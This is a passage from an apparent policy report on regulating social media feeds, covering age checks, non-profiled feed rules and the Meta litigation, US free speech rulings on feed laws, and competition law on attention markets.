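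Fixed rules also remove things that people value. Autoplay helps people who find it painful to use their hands, and an endless feed saves people from loading search results page by page. With an off switch or a default, people can keep these uses by making a few taps, but a ban removes them. The experiments suggest that removing a feature can reduce use, but they don't yet suggest that it improves anyone's mental health. For adults, the evidence therefore supports easily reversible rules much better than bans.

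The two approaches can work together. A short list of fixed rules could cover features that are easy to inspect, such as night-time notifications, and a general duty could cover the rest. The risk is that a company treats the list as everything it has to do and an understaffed authority accepts this.

### The cost of checking ages

To treat children differently, a platform has to know which users are children, so it has to find out something about everybody. If it estimates age from a face or from behaviour, it will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose an app has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its software misclassifies 3% of the adults and 5% of the minors. Then 2.7 million adults have to prove their age or accept the children's version, and half a million minors get the adult one. The company could adjust the software to let fewer minors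 through, but then it would wrongly stop more adults.

Identity documents make age checks more accurate but contain more sensitive data. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe warned that collecting identity credentials, and data linking children to their parents, would attract criminals. Agustín Reyna, the director of the European Consumer Organisation, which has no commercial interest in weak rules, also said that age checks raise serious privacy concerns. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt's *kids act* coverage that the American bill would lead companies to check everyone's age to avoid legal risk, so people could no longer use much of the internet without revealing sensitive data.

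Technology can reduce the privacy risk of age checks. The Commission is preparing an open-source tool designed to let users prove they are old enough without giving the platform their name or date of birth. A trusted body still has to check each user's identity once, though, and people without suitable documents or a recent phone may find the tool hard to use. It also can't stop a parent from handing over an unlocked phone. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’ We Are Looking* (Mackiewicz, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 78% of American adults favoured age verification for social media, though people who favour checks may still dislike uploading a passport.

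The harm to privacy also depends on what happens to people who refuse to prove their age. Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have six months to identify account holders under 15, and would then have to deactivate accounts whose owners' ages they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly certain of the owner's age, for example because the account was old enough or had a credit card attached. An adult with a newer account and no card might have to choose between proving her age and losing years of photos and contacts.

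The design rules would be gentler. Galissaire explains that they would apply by default unless the platform had established that a user was over 18, so an adult who refused an age check would keep her account but lose autoplay. A default that applied to all users and that anyone could change would need no age check, but a 13-year-old could change it as easily as an adult. Lawmakers who want to prevent this have to accept some checking. The evidence for preventing children from changing the settings is stronger for overnight notifications and contact from strangers than for a one-hour limit on each app.

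## Rules on how feeds are ranked

Most rules on interface features leave a company free to rank posts as it likes. Lawmakers and researchers have come up with three ways to regulate the ranking itself.

| Type of rule | What the company must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Offer a feed that uses no profile of the user | Rank by engagement for everyone who doesn't switch |
| Data limit | Rank without certain personal data, usually for minors | Favour posts that hold the average user's attention |
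| Objective | Rank for something besides engagement | Use personal data to do it |

These rules can conflict. A strict data limit makes it harder to rank posts for a user's long-term benefit, because a company that knows nothing about her can't easily predict which posts she will be glad to have seen.

### A choice that didn't last

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main criteria their ranking systems use. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each ranking system that does not rely on profiling. That version need not be chronological or the default, so a list of the most popular posts in the country would comply.

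Meta offered a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and users who chose it got the profiled feed back the next time they opened the app. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam.

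The district court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, the judge reasoned that choosing the non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so moving to another part of the app can't count as a decision to undo that choice. Making people choose again every time causes "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and to make the option easy to reach in several places where it was not, including the Facebook home page and the reels sections of both services.

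Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. On appeal it dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act, although it still disagrees and plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta earns about €10 million in half an hour, and would reach the maximum after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day.

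Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. The orders cover only Dutch users, and the Commission has not issued a detailed interpretation of Article 27. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rules apply across the EU, while a win for Meta could bring back the old design in the Netherlands.

Little is publicly known about how many people use non-profiled feeds. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help find out how often users switch. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were already using X's chronological feed, but they were active American users in 2023, and X shows the two feeds side by side at the top of the app. Instagram puts its non-profiled feed behind a small arrow, which the Amsterdam appeal judges considered clear enough, but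 few people may use a feed they have to find that way.

Few users may choose the non-profiled feed because they prefer the profiled one, or because the option is hidden. Meta could help to show which by comparing how many users chose the non-profiled feed before and after January 2026 in the Netherlands and in Belgium, where the court's orders do not apply. If the Dutch share rose sharply, the old design probably kept people from choosing that feed.

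### China's broader rules

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, give users choices and impose a duty on companies about what their systems optimise for. Article 17 requires companies to offer recommendations that aren't based on a user's personal characteristics, or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels a company has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "likes football". This control would suit someone who wants to keep a personalised feed but remove one obsession from it, and the European rule on non-profiled feeds does not require it.

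Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", which in practice gives the government a say in which political posts people see. A democracy could adopt the user controls without this requirement, but the combination shows why critics worry about letting officials decide what a feed should promote.

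### What counts as an "addictive feed"

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, forbid companies to give under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Under both laws, a feed qualifies if it selects or orders user-made or user-shared posts based even partly on information associated with the viewer or her device. Neither definition requires evidence that the feed is addictive. Each law lists exceptions.

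The differences between the exceptions affect ordinary uses. The table applies the text of the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) and California's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, which contains the definition for SB 976.

| Example | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a search for "swimming" | Exempt if the app selects them only in response to the search | Exempt if the app doesn't keep the search terms linked to the user |
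| Newest posts from followed accounts | Exempt | Exempt, except for audio or video that plays automatically |
| Posts from followed accounts, sorted by predicted engagement | Restricted | Restricted |
| A fixed playlist of songs | Exempt, because the law covers only text, images and video | Possibly restricted if each song starts automatically |

The search exceptions in New York and California are narrow. If a girl searches for swimming videos and the app moves some of them up because she lingered on similar ones last week, it is no longer responding only to her search, and New York's exception may not apply. In California, even saving the search in her account history could put the results outside the exception, since the terms would then remain associated with her.

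Both laws let a teenager see what she chose to follow but stop the company from reordering it based on what it has learned about her. California's autoplay condition would restrict even a chronological feed of her friends' videos if the videos started automatically.

Playlists are the oddest case. California's law counts audio as media, and its exceptions for requested items and for the next item in a sequence both exclude audio that plays automatically. Read literally, the law might require a site where musicians upload their own songs to get a parent's consent before a 17-year-old could play an album straight through. The site could argue that the teenager's request to play the album falls under another exception, for information that isn't persistently associated with the user and doesn't concern what they played before. Lawmakers could avoid the argument by exempting any fixed sequence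 that a user chooses to start.

### Where the American laws stand

New York's attorney general published final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, which take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, they apply to platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that platforms must still give minors whose parents don't consent access to the service without the restricted feed. The statute also forbids companies from making the rest of the service worse for them, except as needed to comply. That protection was missing in the Dutch case. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* reports that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost direct access to features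 such as direct messages, and the appeal court did not rule on this because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about it.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued on 23 November to block New York's law, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

California's SB 976 so far applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it will apply unless the company has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, under *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. Regulations on how companies should determine this are due by the same date, but officials were still reviewing public comments on the draft in late November, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

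A stricter Californian law, AB 1709, followed on 10 September 2026. It bars platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds or autoplay at all. A company can either remove these features from a child's account or delete the account. *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026) reports penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and up to $25,000 for a negligent one. A company that knowingly gave 10,000 children a forbidden feed could owe $500 million. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definition is so broad that the law would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law would have that effect only if companies decided that a plain feed wasn't worth offering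 to children.

Congress has considered similar national rules. The Kids Off Social Media Act would stop platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to under-17s, and a Senate committee approved it in February 2025. The Kids Online Safety Act would let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Neither has become law, and each will lapse if it has not passed both houses when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

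### Adding what users say they want

Limits on data do not change what a company tries to maximise, so anyone who objects to engagement as a goal needs a rule about the goal.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by academic, industry and policy experts, proposes that platforms rank for long-term user value, meaning what people prefer or aspire to over time. To learn this, a company needs information other than engagement, such as survey answers.

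In the opening example, the friend's photo scored 0.45 and the stranger's political remark 0.65 under the original weights. Suppose the company also surveys some users about whether they want more posts like the ones they have just seen, and trains a model to predict the answers. For the user in the example, the model predicts a 60% chance of a yes for the photo and 25% for the remark.

| Weight of the survey prediction | Friend's photo | Stranger's remark | Ranked first |
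|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Remark |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.675 | Remark |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.775 | Remark |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.90 | Photo |

The order changes at a weight of about 0.57. Below that, the company can truthfully say its ranking takes users' wishes into account, although this user's feed still starts with the remark.

The quality of the prediction matters as much as its weight. Few people answer surveys, so the model has far less data to learn from than it does for likes. If it predicts 40% for two posts that users would rate differently, the survey term adds the same amount to both scores and can't change their order, whatever its weight.

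### Holdout groups

*Better Feeds* also proposes testing the long-term effects of design changes with holdout groups. A company keeps a random group of users on the old design for about a year while everyone else receives each update, then compares the two groups.

This can reveal harm that ordinary product tests miss. Suppose that a company makes 20 changes in a year, and that each one raises viewing time by 1% and lowers users' satisfaction by 0.005 standard deviations. The company records everyone's viewing time, so a short test on millions of users easily detects the 1%. Satisfaction has to come from surveys, and a common rule of thumb for the number of answers needed is:

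answers needed in each group ≈ 16 / (size of the effect)²

The company would need about 640,000 answers in each group to detect a fall in satisfaction of 0.005 standard deviations. It will probably see no effect and launch all 20 changes. By the end of the year, viewing time is up 22% and satisfaction is down 0.1 standard deviations, a fall that a holdout could detect with about 1,600 answers in each group.

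A holdout has weaknesses too. It can't show which of the 20 changes caused the harm. People in the holdout still see posts by friends and creators who have adapted to the new design, so the comparison misses some collective effects. If the unhappiest users leave, a survey of those who remain can make a worse feed look better, so the company also has to count departures.

### Approval across political divides

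Ranking posts by readers' survey answers can improve the feed for each reader without improving public debate. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted people's feeds this way, attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Some researchers therefore suggest favouring posts that people on different political sides approve of, an approach known as bridging.

Suppose 90% of left-leaning readers and 30% of right-leaning readers approve of one post, while 55% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size and the software ranks posts by average approval, the first post ranks higher, by 60% to 55%. If it instead ranks each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, the second ranks higher, by 55% to 30%.

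X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections and context written by users. Its software fits a model to volunteers' ratings of each note:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates these numbers from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone how they vote. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes most of its high ratings to viewpoint, so its helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note when that score is high enough.

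Bridging is much easier to use for choosing a few notes than for ordering a whole feed. Most posts, such as those about holidays or football, have no political sides to bridge. Among those that do, bridging disadvantages true claims that one side rejects, and it may favour bland posts over campaigns for an unpopular minority. It also requires the company to estimate each user's political outlook, and European privacy law treats information about political opinions as sensitive. Piccardi and colleagues did not test bridging in their experiment, because they moved posts according to content. There is still too little evidence to justify requiring bridging.

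### What happens without personal data

The best-known measurement of the effect of limiting personal data comes from an experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, described by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. The company stopped using personal data to choose the home-page products for 555,800 randomly selected customers. Clicks on those recommendations fell by about three-quarters, and sales through them fell by about four-fifths.

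Without personal data, the software showed more people the same popular products, and sellers of niche goods lost the most. A limit on personal data meant to restrain large companies could therefore also hurt a small pottery shop, or a musician who has a few thousand scattered fans on a social platform.

The results don't transfer directly to feeds. Someone who opens a shopping app usually wants to find something to buy, so a click is a better sign of value there than on a provocative post. A teenager's feed would also still include the accounts she follows, whereas Alibaba's home page lost its main source of relevance. Even for shopping, the figures may overstate the lasting loss, because customers could still search for products and a company that had to work without personal data would have time to improve its methods. But they are large enough that lawmakers shouldn't assume people will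 barely notice the difference.

Guess and colleagues found that people given a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. A choice rule limits such drawbacks to people who accept them, while a data limit imposes them on every minor who lacks a parent's consent or, under AB 1709, on every child under 16.

### Could a regulator check the objective?

Even the rule that is easiest to check was hard to check in the Netherlands, where Bits of Freedom spent months testing whether Meta was obeying two fairly simple orders. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had the new one. Meta also often shows different groups of users different versions of a page to see which works best. An unexpected screen could therefore have been an experiment, a bug or a breach, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu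 is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). By August the group had concluded that Meta seemed to be complying.

An objective is harder to check because it isn't written in one place. Engineers pursue it when they set the weights, choose what to train the models on and decide which changes to launch, and managers pursue it when they decide whose work earns a bonus.

Records of past launches would be more informative than a company's policy documents. Suppose 30 of the changes a company tested last year raised viewing time but lowered survey ratings, and it launched 27 of them. That company is putting viewing time ahead of survey ratings. The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission require the largest platforms to explain how they design and test their ranking systems, so a European regulator could ask for these records.

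A company could still technically comply by giving the survey prediction a tiny weight, or by asking for ratings straight after a funny clip, when people are most likely to be pleased. Users would probably give lower ratings if they were asked the next morning whether last night's session was worth the time. A regulator could reduce this risk by writing the question itself and having an independent body survey random users, including those in a holdout group and those who had recently quit.

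The regulator would then check results instead of the ranking system's objective, so it wouldn't have to interpret the code. But an election or a war can lower satisfaction as easily as a change in ranking can, so the regulator should compare the holdout group with other users over the same period rather than set a fixed score for companies to reach. It would be reasonable to require companies to publish that comparison now. Fining them for poor results would require more confidence than researchers currently have that the survey measures what people value.

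## Whether free speech law protects ranking

An American regulator who wanted to tell a company how to rank posts would face an objection that has little to do with evidence of harm. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against the government, and companies have used it to challenge many of the state laws on feeds. Their argument runs:

1. Choosing and ordering other people's speech is itself a form of expression.
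2. A ranking system chooses and orders other people's speech.
3. A law that restricts expression needs strong justification.

So a rule on ranking needs strong justification, and experiments that find small average effects may not supply it.

The Supreme Court has long accepted that selecting what to include can be a form of expression. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. But an alphabetical phone book implies no opinion of the people it lists, and the dispute over ranking is largely about whether a feed is more like a phone book or a newspaper's front page, which reflects its editors' judgment.

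### Moody v. NetChoice

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, the trade group that later challenged New York's feed law, sued with another industry association. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds, not everything the laws covered. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Florida case is now heading for trial.

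The majority still gave the lower courts guidance, explaining that a platform makes expressive choices when it removes or demotes posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those choices to get a mix of opinions it prefers.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered such feeds in a separate opinion, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She also asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove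 "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful.

Her doubts matter because only five of the nine justices, including her, joined the whole majority opinion (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Lawyers disagree about how much the opinion protects. *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024) concludes that it protects selecting and promoting posts even when software does the work. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) reads it as protecting only curation that enforces a platform's content rules.

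### How strong the justification must be

Suppose a city bans loudspeakers in a park after 10 p.m. The ban treats a sermon and a football commentary alike, so a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The city would need an important purpose, such as letting people sleep, and could not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. If the city banned only political speeches, the rule would depend on content, so the court would apply strict scrutiny. The city would need a compelling purpose and proof that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, which governments rarely manage. A ban on barbecues restricts no speech, so it needs only a reasonable basis.

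The choice between these tests could decide cases about laws on teenagers and social media. When the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, it applied strict scrutiny and dismissed studies that showed only a correlation with aggression. Most of the evidence on social media and teenage depression has the same weakness. In 2025 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, and upheld it. AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* lists the relevance of these two precedents among the main points on which judges disagree.

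The type of lawsuit also matters. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that a law violates its own rights. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the law for everyone, and has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If a law covers 1,000 services and a challenger proves that it violates the rights of YouTube and Facebook, the court still has to consider the other 998. NetChoice has lost several cases because it didn't meet this standard, but those losses don't mean that the laws are constitutional.

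### California's law, provision by provision

*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) is the Ninth Circuit's opinion on SB 976, a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors and sets several defaults that parents can change.

| Provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for a personalised feed | Not blocked | NetChoice had not shown how the many different feeds covered by the law work |
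| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked | The rule depends on content, and California had less restrictive options |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | The rule ignores content and is narrow enough to pass intermediate scrutiny |
| Limits on notifications at certain hours | Blocked by the trial judge | California did not appeal |
| Age checks from 2027 | Not decided | California had not yet written the detailed rules |

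The two defaults show that a rule's treatment under free speech law depends heavily on whether it concerns content. Under the like-count rule, an app could show a girl a post, and presumably tell her that others had reacted to it, but not how many had liked it. The law therefore restricted a particular message. Nelson suggested that California could instead encourage companies to offer voluntary filters. The private-account default limits who can see and answer a minor's posts, regardless of the content of the posts or answers.

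The feed rule returned to court because the Ninth Circuit had wanted individual companies to explain their own algorithms. Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* in November 2025, and Google and TikTok also sued.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rule (Davila 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He separated two stages in each company's system. First the company applies its content rules, for example by removing hate speech, which expresses a moral judgement and which SB 976 does not affect. Then software ranks what remains by each user's predicted engagement. Davila found that this personalisation probably expresses nothing and is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A feed full of cat videos, for example, reflects the user's perceived interest in cats, not the opinion of YouTube's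 executives.

The companies replied that people set the software's goal. Davila answered that choosing to maximise engagement is not a message either, because the company leaves the software to determine what each user will find interesting.

This argument is persuasive about individual posts but less so about the ranking formula. YouTube told the court that it optimises for "long-term user satisfaction", and a company that prefers this to viewing time has arguably judged what is worth watching. A tabloid editor who chooses stories by last week's sales is still an editor. The judge could reply that the editor knows what the stories say. But he took the comparison of feeds to "dumb pipes" from a separate opinion in *Moody* that only three justices signed, so a higher court may disagree. The companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*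 (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the rule in the meantime.

If the ruling stands, a company that promotes opinions its executives share will have more protection than one that gives each user what she seems to want. That result is awkward for anyone who worries about companies' power over public opinion. The ruling could also leave some feeds without protection from either Section 230 or the First Amendment. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes that Davila's order casts doubt on the idea that a feed which loses the first protection gains the second.

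Lawmakers could probably most easily defend a rule that lets users switch to a non-profiled feed, since the company can keep its own ranking for everyone who doesn't switch. California's limit on data has survived so far. A law requiring companies to favour posts that both political sides approve of would be far riskier, because the state would be deciding which opinions get promoted, much as Florida and Texas tried to do.

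### Time limits, accounts and warnings

Virginia's limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s fared worse than California's feed rule. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the state on 27 February 2026 from enforcing the limit against NetChoice's members. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles held that the law depended on content because it exempted news, sports, entertainment, shopping and gaming sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026). Virginia told the appeals court that the limit put only "incidental hurdles" in children's way and compared its age checks to showing identification for alcohol. The Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 to keep the law blocked during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*.

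Virginia could remove the exemptions, but the limit would then also apply to news and football, and so restrict more speech. States have had more success through negotiation. In its settlement with the states, Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and to hide their like counts by default, although courts have blocked laws imposing similar rules.

Laws about who may open an account did better in court in 2026. Ohio requires parental consent for under-16s, and on 18 June the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the state. CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* reports that Judge Eric Clay, in the lead opinion, called the requirement a "marginal burden". He reasoned that unsupervised use was the harm, so a parent's involvement directly addressed it. JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* quotes his warning that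 states could not use this to censor information about American history or medical services.

The Ohio ruling gives other states limited guidance because the second judge in the majority wrote separately (Clay, 2026, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*). NetChoice plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

The Eleventh Circuit ruled for two states in October. Georgia requires age checks and parental consent for under-16s, and limits the personal data platforms may use to advertise to them. NetChoice's facial challenge failed because it had not provided a full list of its members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The judges added that Section 230 does not bar the advertising limit, because the limit regulates what platforms themselves do with data.

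Florida bars under-14s from having accounts on platforms with listed "addictive" features and heavy use by children, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the Eleventh Circuit overturned an injunction against the law. In an earlier ruling, in November 2025, the court agreed that the law affected protected expression but found it content-neutral and likely to pass intermediate scrutiny, according to PYMNTS. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's remark that Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, was as likely to be affected as Instagram.

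The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions. In July it let Texas enforce, while lawsuits continue, a law requiring parents' permission for most app downloads (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*).

Warning labels raise a different problem because the state is compelling a company to speak, not restricting what it says. Minnesota requires a mental health warning when people log in, and NetChoice argues that this turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. American courts more readily accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. "You have watched for 90 minutes" would easily qualify, but "Social media harms teenagers' mental health" might not, since researchers still disagree about it.

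### Where content ends and design begins

In the injury lawsuits, one way to separate design from content was to imagine replacing every post while keeping the features. A like count would still be there, so it would be treated as design. In free speech cases, judges ask instead whether a rule depends on what somebody communicates, and the number of likes communicates something.

| What a law might restrict | Likely treatment |
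|---|---|
| Ranking that enforces the company's own rules against hate speech | Protected expression, so the state would need a very strong reason |
| Ranking that maximises viewing time | Unsettled, because Davila found no expression but a broad reading of *Moody* would protect it |
| Autoplay | Probably intermediate scrutiny at most, since the rule is the same for every video |
| A visible count of likes | Strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit |

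The two kinds of ranking may be hard to separate. A company could demote borderline posts by subtracting points from the same score that includes its predictions of viewing time. A law that changed how the company calculated that score might also interfere with its content rules.

TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that opposed Florida's law in court, argues that recommendations and endless scrolling are "basic editorial judgments". That is plausible for recommendations. It is harder to see what a company expresses by playing the next video automatically instead of offering the same video with a play button. A state would still need some evidence to defend a rule on autoplay, and the Netflix experiment would help. Requiring companies to let users turn autoplay off would be easier to defend than banning it.

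Florida's list of addictive features includes like counts, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. A state in the Eleventh Circuit may therefore be able to keep a 13-year-old off a platform partly because it shows like counts, while California can't make the same platform hide them from her by default. The difference has a legal logic, because Florida's law applies whatever the number is and whatever the posts say. But the result is strange, because the rule that survived takes away far more speech than California's would have.

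Arkansas has gone further than listing features by forbidding algorithms and designs that could "cause" a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs, commit suicide or become addicted to social media, as MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports. NetChoice is challenging the law, and a judge may well see it as a rule about content, because a video app could hardly assess its risk of causing eating disorders without considering what the videos show.

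### The people on the other side of the screen

The First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving speech. Nelson noted that SB 976 removes no posts, since minors can still search for a video or follow its creator. Calvert (2026) objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. A 15-year-old girl just diagnosed with diabetes may not know which accounts to look for, and a personalised feed might show them to her within a day.

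But it could do so only by inferring that she is interested in diabetes, which she may not want an advertising company to know. The First Amendment doesn't protect her from that inference, because it restrains governments, not companies. She needs a privacy law, which the company may challenge as a restriction on its speech. Letting her choose between feeds serves both of her interests, because she can decide whether better recommendations are worth being profiled.

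Requiring parental consent gives that decision to parents. This is reasonable for many children, but a gay teenager with hostile parents may lose the feed that would have shown him he was not alone. Mark Walker, the trial judge who first blocked Florida's law, wrote that young people are "not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents". Giles found that Virginia's age checks would also impede adults' access to speech, since adults would have to prove their age to read what they could previously read freely.

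### Proportionality and the French ruling

European courts also protect freedom of expression, but they judge a restriction by asking whether it pursues a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable and necessary for that aim, and whether the burden it places on people's rights is proportionate. They don't usually begin by asking whether the restriction depends on content. A European judge could therefore accept that ranking is expression and still uphold a modest rule on it.

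France's Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, applied this approach to a ban on social media for under-15s. Its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), published on 14 August, accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, harassment and pornography could justify limiting their access, but struck down the ban for two main reasons.

The ban covered nearly every platform where people can connect and share content, regardless of its features, dangers or safeguards. Parliament had exempted online encyclopaedias and educational directories, but not hobby forums, mutual-aid sites or games with social features, so the ban could apply to services with no established risk. Parents could not lift or narrow the ban, and it took no account of a child's maturity or family situation. According to the French Sénat, the Council of State, which advises the government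 on draft laws, had warned that a general ban did not balance these rights.

The Conseil constitutionnel also objected on privacy grounds. The ban would have required everyone, including adults, to prove their age, but Parliament had set no conditions or limits on how they would do so.

Virginia's law faced legal problems because of its exemptions, while the French law faced them partly because it had too few. Under American law, each exemption for a kind of content makes strict scrutiny more likely, but under proportionality, exempting low-risk services makes a law easier to justify. Florida's success suggests that limiting a law to risky features may satisfy both systems.

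The French ruling does not bind the European Union, and Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action* quotes a lawyer who doubts that it will deter EU lawmakers. The proposed KIDS Act avoids one of the French law's faults by applying its age limit only to services with at least one risky feature. If the EU's Court of Justice reviewed the Act, the role it gives parents would be more open to challenge, because parents could not extend the one-hour limit for a 13-year-old.

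## Competition law and interoperability

A government that can't easily tell a company how to rank posts could instead try to give users better alternatives. Supporters of this approach argue that a company with few serious rivals can show more advertisements, collect more data and neglect its feed because its users will put up with it, and that it would have to treat them better if they could easily leave.

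Competition law can reduce these harms only if authorities recognise market power when users pay nothing, and if companies compete for attention by pleasing people rather than by making their apps harder to put down.

### Market power at a price of zero

To decide which products compete, authorities usually ask whether a single company controlling a group of products could profitably raise their prices by about 5% for a lasting period. If a company that owned every butter brand would lose too many customers to margarine to profit from the increase, butter and margarine belong in the same market. This test doesn't work for Facebook because it is free, and a 5% increase on a price of zero leaves the price unchanged.

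Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Blind Spot* (2019) that laws designed for cash markets overlook the attention users give up. He calls companies such as Google and Facebook "attention brokers" because they attract people's attention and resell it to advertisers. He suggests replacing the 5% price rise in the standard test for defining a market with an increase in advertising.

Suppose one company controlled every app in a possible market, and people spent 30 minutes a day on them and saw one ad a minute. If the company showed 5% more ads per minute at the same price per ad, the increase would be profitable as long as viewing time fell by less than about 4.8%. If people cut back to 29 minutes, the company would still profit, and the apps would form a market of their own. If they cut back to 28, it would lose money on the change, and the competition authority would have to widen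 the market to include whatever people switched to.

This test can mislead because the amount of advertising has little effect on how much time people spend on a platform. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes an experiment in which Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time there. If the response is proportional, 5% more ads would cut viewing time by about a third of 1%, and Facebook would look like a market of its own. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2025) also found that users respond little to the amount of advertising. This small response alone can't establish whether ads hardly bother users or users have nowhere better to go.

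An authority could instead ask whether the company could profitably make its apps 5% worse overall. This test would cover privacy and design as well as ads, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the quality of a feed.

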